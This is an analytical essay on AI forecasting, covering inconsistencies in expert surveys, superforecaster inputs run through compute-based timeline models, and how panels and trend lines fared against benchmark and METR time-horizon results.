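Among respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance, the gap is 50 years, not 69. Adamczewski found that, for dates late this century, the probabilities people gave for occupations cluster near zero and near one. An average of such answers can be very unstable. Suppose 49% of respondents are certain that full automation will be feasible by 2080, and 51% are certain that it won't be before 2200. The average then reaches 50% only after 2200, but if two in every hundred respondents move from the second group to the first, it reaches 50% by 2080. The real answers are less extreme,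 but the averaged curve is still very flat. In Adamczewski's recalculation, it passes 50% in 2110 and does not reach 80% until 2843. The answers therefore only loosely determine the date of 2116, although the gap is already large before any averaging.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The second gap is in the task column of the same table. Respondents who named a year put a 50% chance 20 years away, but those who gave a probability for 20 years from now gave 30%. After curve-fitting, the 50% chance is 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally.

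The 2016 survey showed the same pattern. The median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, but those asked for the probability within 40 years put it at 30%. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the two wordings on ten narrower milestones, such as writing a hit song. Asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five of them, the same for three and earlier for two.

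Both groups read the same definition of the same event, so the gap can't come from forecasting different things. Someone with a settled view of the future would give answers that fall on the same curve in either format. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate.

### Possible explanations for the occupation gap

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the difference between tasks and occupations. Respondents may have no stable forecast and produce one only when asked, so small changes in wording have large effects. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". Many of the researchers work on problems such as computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered when machines will do everything. The second gap is good evidence for this explanation,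 because a change of format alone doubled the wait. But instability doesn't explain why occupations always get the later date, so something in the occupation question must push answers in that direction.

The wording of the questions rules out adoption, but respondents may not have followed it. The word "occupation" might have made them think of employers, unions, licensing laws and customers who prefer a person. If so, they would have been forecasting adoption, and the gap would be a target mismatch. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention this possibility in the preprint of the study, based on their experience testing the questions. They also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task".

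The survey offers some indirect evidence on both ideas. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. If respondents saw physical work as the main obstacle, construction and repair jobs should have been near the top. Licensing could matter in healthcare, but it does little to protect programmers or mathematicians. Most respondents seem to have had intellectually hard jobs in mind.

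The order of the questions may matter more. The occupation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then chose a job they expected to be among the last automated and gave a date for it, and only then answered the question about all occupations. The task group was not asked these questions first. Full automation can't happen until the hardest job is automated, so thinking about a hard job first should lead to a later date, and perhaps a more careful one. The task group may have pictured a typical task and given too little weight to the word "every".

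Another result from 2023 supports this. Respondents expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, but to be able to do every task in only 24. The two questions define feasibility slightly differently, but the date for every task should not be earlier than the date for one very hard task. People seem to give a hard case more weight when a question names it than when a general phrase covers it.

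The task question also included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question did not. For this to explain the gap, respondents would have to think disruption very likely. The mean answer was a 55% chance within 40 years for tasks and a 25% chance within 50 years for occupations. Even if disruption made automation impossible, its probability would have to be at least 55% to reduce the first figure to the second, or at least 80% using the median answers. The survey had no question about how likely disruption is, but such pessimism seems unlikely among people who expect so much progress on individual tasks.

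The survey also allows a third estimate, based on past progress. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. This doesn't show that the earlier date is right, because the last area to reach human-level performance could take much longer than 19 years.

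An experiment could separate the remaining explanations. One group would work through the list of jobs before answering the task question, and another would answer the occupation question without the list. If the dates people give depend on whether they saw the list, question order is the cause, but if the dates depend only on the question's wording, the cause is what people understand by "occupation".

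### Milestones that AI has reached

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can already be scored. Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the experts' forecasts. In a corrected version of the analysis, Levermore gives the experts a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Multiplying the predicted time to every milestone by 1.5 would have worsened the experts' score to 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.29.

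The experts were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Someone who knew in advance that AI would reach 10 of the 32 milestones, and gave each of the 32 a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The experts' individual dates did contain some information, since Levermore got a worse score after shuffling them among the milestones.

The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same list. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none arrived later or on time. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date. Some of the milestones had already been reached before the survey. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the respondents did not expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

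Questions about things that have already happened may confuse people, so Alexander looked separately at five milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these to take four to ten years. The judges' grades are partly subjective, but small changes to them would not turn a few months into several years.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something moderately hard, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates would have stayed the same if forecasters had fixed dates in mind, and shifted six years later if they had fixed distances in mind. The median milestone's date shifted later by three years. The good results from 2016 may therefore be partly due to luck, because a distance of about seven years happened to be right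 for a high school history essay in 2016 but was far too long by 2022.

### The change between 2022 and 2023

The date for every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Over the next fourteen months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The added publication venues don't explain the change, since researchers who had published at the original two conferences gave answers similar to everyone else's. The question format doesn't explain it either. In 2023, the format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years, which was still shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

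The expected wait for every task fell from 38 years to 24, and the expected wait for every occupation fell from 142 to 93. The second drop is much larger in years, but both are a little over a third. The narrower milestones moved only one year earlier on average, but a year had also passed, so a milestone that had been five years away was now about three years away. Respondents seem to have shortened all their waits by a similar factor, as people might after a general change of impression. They would have less reason to do so if they had estimated each event separately.

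This makes the survey more useful for tracking opinion than for predicting when events will happen. Under each wording, it detected a large change in opinion. But changing the wording from tasks to occupations multiplied the expected wait by almost four, a much larger effect than a year of exceptional AI news had. Researchers who had already expected progress about that fast would also have had little reason to change their dates so much.

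### Which answer gets reported

Readers mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. Grace (2022) warned in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations.

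Adamczewski proposes merging the answers to both questions with equal weight and taking the median, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This would stop writers from choosing the date that suits them. But neither question produced the 2073 date, and equal weighting treats the two wordings as equally good measures of one opinion. Adamczewski acknowledges that expert opinion might be better described as "undefined or unstable", but argues that the results are only useful if somebody combines them, and that the original analysts already merge the two answer formats.

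Researchers can also get the wording wrong when they report the answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would still answer 23%. The institute changed its report to match the question.

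## Forecasters whose inputs did not match their conclusions

In another 2022 project, forecasters estimated how fast AI spending would grow and algorithms would improve, as well as the chance that AI would transform the economy by 2070. Their answers conflicted, but this became clear only when researchers later put the spending and algorithm estimates into a compute extrapolation. With the superforecasters' inputs, the extrapolation gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the median superforecaster's direct estimate was 3.75%.

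### The tournament and the model

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and other fields. Over four stages, they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The Institute gave prizes for well-written explanations of their forecasts. For questions about the distant future, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

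Afterwards, participants took a follow-up survey alone, with no reward for accuracy. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023. ChatGPT came out during those months, as Hadshar (2023) notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

The compute extrapolation was the Direct Approach, which Epoch AI released as an interactive model in May 2023. It resembles Cotra's biological anchors model, but it derives the computation needed from a scaling law instead of from biology. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how a language model's errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. The Direct Approach uses this one:

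L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of human text. N is the number of adjustable parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because human writing is never fully predictable. The last two terms therefore measure how much the model's writing differs from a person's.

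The smaller that difference is, the more text a judge must read to tell the two apart. Epoch AI assumed that AI would be transformative once a judge needed somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens to distinguish its scientific writing from an expert's. The median guess in the model is that a person needs 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, so if a person needs 20,000 tokens, an ideal judge needs about 380. To reach odds of ten to one within 380 tokens, the ideal judge must gain ln 10 / 380, or about 0.006, from each token, so the last two terms of the formula must add up to that amount. With the model's constants, the combination of N and D that achieves this with the least compute takes about 6 × 10³³ FLOP to train.

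Epoch AI treats these figures as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human text. The model therefore shifts them towards 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, which lowers the requirement in this example to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It then projects spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress, and assumes transformative AI arrives once a developer can afford to meet the requirement. The model is run many times with different values for each input, and the share of runs in which transformative AI arrives by a given year is the probability that it arrives by then.

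### The tournament's inputs in the model

In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) replaced three of the model's inputs with figures from the tournament and left the rest unchanged. The table converts the rates of algorithmic progress from orders of magnitude into yearly factors.

| | Default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | 1.6–4.5-fold | 1.2–1.6-fold | 1.4–1.7-fold |
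| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Growth in that cost per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending made the most difference to the dates, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost hardly mattered.

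The ranges in the first and third rows are not comparable. The default ranges are 80% confidence intervals. For the tournament, Hadshar took the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles, and calculated the growth between the two forecast years for each. This method understates the uncertainty about growth of any forecaster who thinks spending might start low and end high.

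The growth rates also cover different periods. The tournament's spending growth is an average from 2024 to 2050, while the model's default applies only until spending nears a cap, set as a share of world output. With the midpoints of the default ranges, spending reaches the cap around 2040 and grows by an average of about 36% a year from 2024 to 2050, which is still more than three times the top of the superforecasters' range.

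The algorithm figures come from a question about ImageNet, the image dataset that Hernandez and Brown used. Some forecasters expected slow gains because researchers might lose interest in making image classifiers more efficient, but that loss of interest would reveal little about language models. The Direct Approach includes a multiplier for the difference between vision systems and potentially transformative ones, but the multiplier's value came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff.

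The 53% output is also approximate. The model gives slightly different results each time it runs, so Hadshar averaged five sets of results. One caveat in the same post gives 35% and 46% where its tables give 53% and 65%. Three days after publication, Epoch AI also fixed a bug that had made the requirement far too low in a small percentage of simulations. These problems do not come close to accounting for the difference between 53% and 3.75%.

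### Possible explanations

The superforecasters' inputs account for the fall from 76% to 53%, but something else must account for the further fall to 3.75%.

The forecasters may not believe that enough computation would produce transformative AI. The tournament had no question about how much computation it would take, and Hadshar thinks the forecasters would very likely reject the model's assumptions. Some teams wrote that scaling laws might fail and that progress would then need new breakthroughs. If this doubt is the whole explanation, the forecasters should give low probabilities to powerful AI under any definition.

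The direct answers and the model's may also refer to different events. The follow-up survey defined transformative AI by growth, as a year when world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. In the Direct Approach, AI only has to write science as well as an expert. Someone could expect such a system by 2060 and still doubt that the economy would grow by 15% in a year, because regulation, slow adoption or energy shortages could limit growth. If so, asking about AI's ability instead of economic growth should bring the direct answers closer to the model's.

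Or the forecasters' beliefs may be inconsistent. Contradictions should then turn up between answers that anyone can compare without a model.

The forecasters answered several other questions that help to separate these explanations. The figures are from Hadshar's post on timelines.

| Question | Asked in | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of "advanced AI" (median) | Tournament | 2060 | 2046 |
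| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | Tournament | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| The same by 2100 | Tournament | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 | Follow-up | 13% | 25% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | Follow-up | 3.75% | 16% |
| The same by 2100 | Follow-up | 3% | 10% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. This question comes closest to the ability that the Direct Approach forecasts, and the forecasters' answers nearly match the model's dates. The superforecasters' median of 2060 is five years earlier than the model's date with their inputs, and the experts' median of 2046 is six years earlier. The small gaps fit a target mismatch much better than a general rejection of the model, although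 the forecasters could have reached similar dates by different reasoning.

The AGI question in the follow-up fits less well. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and the median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had given a 20.5% chance to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. Full substitution may be a stricter standard than Bostrom's, but the medians also come from different groups, since about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question and 78 answered the follow-up. The result barely changes if we count only the tournament answers of people who also took the follow-up, but the follow-up median still includes dozens of people who had not answered the Bostrom question.

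In the last two rows, both groups' medians fall between 2070 and 2100, although an event can't be less likely by the later date. The medians could fall only if some respondents contradicted themselves by giving the later date a lower probability. Answers about AGI also changed with the type of question. Only 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. For experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. These inconsistencies show that the answers were not firmly held, as in the surveys of AI researchers, but the medians fall by at most six percentage points, and the gap to explain is nearly fifty.

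A single forecaster could consistently hold all the main answers. Suppose there is a 53% chance that developers can afford the required computation by 2070, a 25% chance that this leads to AGI by then, and a 29% chance that AGI leads to 15% growth by then. Multiplying the first two gives the superforecasters' 13% for AGI, and multiplying all three gives their 3.8% for 15% growth. The same calculation for the experts needs conditional chances of 38% and 64%. Nobody asked the forecasters for these conditional probabilities, which would have shown much more clearly than the main answers where the two groups disagreed.

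### The same comparison with Cotra's model

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar ran the same test on Cotra's model, keeping Cotra's estimates of the computation required in 2020.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
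| Time for the training requirement to halve | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra but much slower growth in spending, and the difference in spending again mattered most. Some of the difference in hardware arises because the tournament forecasts were for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts and improvements specific to machine learning.

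With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about 35% by 2070, compared with their direct answer of 3.75%. The gap is smaller than with the Direct Approach, but it remains under any reasonable change to the inputs. Even the most conservative set of superforecaster inputs gives 7% by 2050, which is higher than their direct answer for 2070. The gap must therefore come from the structure of the model, the training requirement that the forecasters never estimated, or the definition.

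The two models derive their training requirements from different evidence, so the scaling-law calculation alone does not explain the repeated gap. But both depend on the assumption that transformative AI is available once a developer can afford the computation.

### Spending forecasts and what developers spent

Many forecasters started from current training costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some teams wrote that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others expected a shortage of training text to keep models small, pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or suggested that recent spending had been researchers showing off. Forecasters with higher figures cited competition between rich companies and the money they expected AI to earn.

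The superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024 was probably too low when they made it. Hadshar cites an estimate that OpenAI had spent $50 million training GPT-4 by August 2022. The tournament closed months before OpenAI released the model, so the forecasters could not have known its cost. Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* gives the 2025 AI Index's estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, as $192 million. That estimate uses cloud rental prices, which produce figures about twice as high as the cost of using owned hardware, according to *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). Halving it gives $96 million, which is still above both the superforecasters' and the experts' medians for 2024.

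By 2025 the error was much larger. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, which was released that July. If the superforecasters' $35 million doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches only about $300 million in 2050. So xAI passed their implied 2050 median 25 years early, by more than inflation can explain. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice the cost of Grok 4, a smaller error in the other direction.

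Estimates of how fast training costs are growing depend on which training runs the analyst counts. Cottier and colleagues counted models that were among the ten largest when they came out. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks only the most expensive run to date and reports roughly tenfold growth between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about a doubling each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the highest figure, 3.5-fold growth a year.

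| Forecast or measurement | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2024–2050 | 6–11% |
| Experts | 2024–2050 | 6–20% |
| Direct Approach, original default | from 2023 | 34–91% |
| Direct Approach, default since October 2023 | from 2023 | 146–246% |
| Cottier and colleagues, top-ten models | 2016–2024 | 140% |
| Poleg, most expensive run to date | 2023–2026 | about 100% |
| Epoch AI, training costs | as of November 2026 | 250% |

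Every measured rate is at least five times the top of the experts' range. The original default was also too low, but much closer. Epoch AI had based that default on the trend for the largest runs, and switched in October 2023 to the trend for all significant runs. These measurements cover only the first years of a forecast that extends to 2050, but spending would now have to fall for the superforecasters' median to be right.

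The gap between the forecasters' inputs and their conclusions would not have helped anyone find this error. A superforecaster who noticed the conflict in 2022 and trusted the 3.75% would have concluded that the inputs were too high, and lowering the spending forecast would have made it worse. Comparing that forecast with the historical trend suggested that it was too low, because the two ranges did not overlap.

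The forecasters' doubts about AI may also have lowered their spending forecast. Companies spend more on training when they expect AI to earn more, so someone who accepted the Direct Approach's training requirement would probably have predicted higher spending too. The hybrid model combined the spending that sceptics expected with a requirement that many of them would have rejected, so its 53% result may not reflect anyone's view.

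Correcting the inputs widened the disagreement. After Epoch AI raised its defaults for spending and algorithmic progress and made some smaller changes, the model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2029, and the probability of it arriving by 2050 rose from 70% to 85%.

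## Benchmark scores: forecasting panels against trend lines

Benchmark results arrive every few months, so forecasts of them can be checked long before forecasts for 2050. Since 2021, panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Trend lines fitted to the whole record also underestimated it, while those fitted to the latest year or two were much closer.

### The 2021 contest and the persuasion tournament

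In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. His talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022) covers one of them, MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters' median was about 13% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, nearly three years ahead of the forecast. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in dozens of subjects, the forecasters expected 57% and the best model scored 68%.

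In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt found that both scores were in the far upper tail of the forecasts. A participating forecaster replied that Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty anyone could enter. Without the limit, the MMLU score might have fallen inside this forecaster's 90% range, but the MATH score would very likely still have been above the 95th percentile.

In 2021, the only results on MATH came from GPT-2, with extra training, and GPT-3, with a few worked examples. Neither used chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning, or self-consistency, in which it answers many times and the most common answer counts. Minerva used both, and Google had also trained it on a large amount of mathematical text. Anyone who projected the early scores forward was assuming fixed effort, meaning that developers would keep working on the benchmark about as hard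 as before and in much the same way.

The 2022 persuasion tournament included short-term AI questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute scored in 2025. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. For the scores that models reached by June 2025, the superforecasters had given 9.3% on MATH and 7.2% on MMLU, while the experts had given 21.4% and 25%. One general speed-up in AI would cause all of these misses, so they are not independent. Still, the experts were closer each time, and they had also expected advanced AI 14 years sooner than the superforecasters did.

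Forecasters could correct themselves after seeing the new results. Steinhardt registered his predictions in July 2022, a few weeks after the surprise on MATH. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he compared them with the other forecasts for June 2023. His and those from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best and were well calibrated.

### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had expected it slightly too soon. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected within six months usually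 took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
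| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores than most forecasters on FrontierMath and well above the average forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecasts were even further off. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output or employment by now.

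The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought problems with known answers might be much easier than problems that need a new idea. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the time of her review *Hurtling through 2026*, about seven months later, she had decided that this prediction had failed, though she found the case less clear when she examined it.

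Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last or growth would return to its earlier rate, so he often chose a number halfway between. He also treated equal gains in score as equal amounts of progress, but at a steady growth rate a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

Todd's doubling rule can't hold at high scores, because a score of 60% can't double. A common alternative is to draw a straight line in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. The next table projects FrontierMath scores to September 2026 with both a plain straight line and a log-odds line. Each line starts at the end of 2024 and passes through the 40.7% that models had reached by the end of 2025. The starting score is uncertain because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to 24% in the last weeks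 of 2024.

| Starting score | Prediction for September 2026, line in percentage points | Prediction for September 2026, line in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, after o3 | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. Switching to log odds adds 21 points to the prediction if the line starts from 2%, but only 2 points if it starts from 24%. A forecaster who treated o3 as a single jump and expected slower progress afterward would have predicted about 55%, while one who counted the jump as part of the trend and used log odds would have been nearly right. Todd had less information, because he made his forecast before the end-of-2025 score was known. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of that year and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

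A trend based on two points is weak, and a single benchmark may have unusual questions. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI combines several mathematics tests by estimating each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, which puts all the models on one scale.

### Panels that were close, and a tournament without overall bias

Forecasting panels did not underestimate progress on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey taken around the end of 2024. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%, while the actual score was 72.6%. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

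The survey's FrontierMath forecast also conflicts with the later panel's. The survey forecast was 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, among the more optimistic panellists, expected 32% by the end of 2026. Record scores can't fall, so at least one of these forecasts had to be wrong. Neither group contradicted itself, but a panellist who had looked up the earlier survey would have had a reason to reconsider before the result came in.

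The best evidence that forecasters don't generally underestimate comes from a Metaculus tournament. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of these, an analyst calculated what percentage of the forecast's probability lay below the true value. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. In a statistical test, they did not differ significantly from an even spread.

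Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators. These errors cancelled when the analyst pooled the questions. The tournament's results on benchmarks match the other evidence.

The analyst considered whether AI might advance quickly on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag, but also saw problems with the questions behind this contrast. Many of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. Most questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that people overestimate AI progress outside benchmarks, and the revenue figures since then are evidence against that.

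### METR's time horizon after March 2025

METR published its trend before the data that could test it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The table extends both rates for 20 months, along with a halfway rate like the one Todd describes using.

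| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Predicted horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Whole record from 2019 | 7 hours |
| 5.5 months | Halfway between the other two | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 2024 alone | 32 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks by November 2026. The forecast from a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of almost four, and the forecast from a four-month doubling time was slightly too high. A doubling time midway between the two gave less than half the observed figure. Growing from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, while METR's own estimate, fitted across many models, is 3.6 months.

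The long-run trend failed gradually. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows leading models of 2025 reaching the task lengths predicted by the seven-month trend only one to three months early, a lead small enough that it could have been chance. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had considered it possible that models would reach eight hours by August 2025, but he saw no very large jumps, only growth somewhat faster than the old rate. His figure for 2024 is about six months, while METR thought it might be four, so people using the same measure disagreed about how much growth had sped up.

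In January 2026, Cotra combined the two trends in much the same way as Todd. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. A few weeks later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she changed her guess to more than 100. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast. This isn't conclusive, because the new tasks may be harder than old ones of the same length, but she seems to have overcorrected after a single strong result.

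Another 2026 forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that this share cannot keep rising at that pace. In November, METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then, though the forecast period runs through 2027.

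Both trend lines also assume a constant rate. When METR tested other shapes on data up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises without limit as it approaches a fixed date. That test could not detect later changes. A METR report on Anthropic, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half.

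Another argument is that growth in the time horizon should keep speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common view that a model able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader objected that being able to finish a task of several weeks doesn't make junior programmers as good as senior ones at leading a project that takes years. If the reader is right, longer tasks require new skills, and there is no reason to expect this particular acceleration.

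### Choices behind the trend

METR averages the times of the people who succeed at each task, and each model attempts the task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that analysts fit an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The trend comes from plotting the logarithm of h against the models' release dates.

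The formula assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

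Leading models must have passed through the easy stretch shortly before they reached an hour in March 2025, so the stretch may explain some of the speed-up that METR saw in 2024. It can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, because all of that growth lies beyond the stretch.

Human times are uncertain as well, since METR's average leaves out failed attempts and some tasks have only an estimated time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because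 the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. METR has not released the data needed to check this.

If the estimated horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, the forecast date shifts by about four months at the current doubling rate. The choice of years used to fit the trend matters more. The horizon takes 33 months to grow from one hour to 27 hours if it doubles every seven months, and 19 months if it doubles every four.

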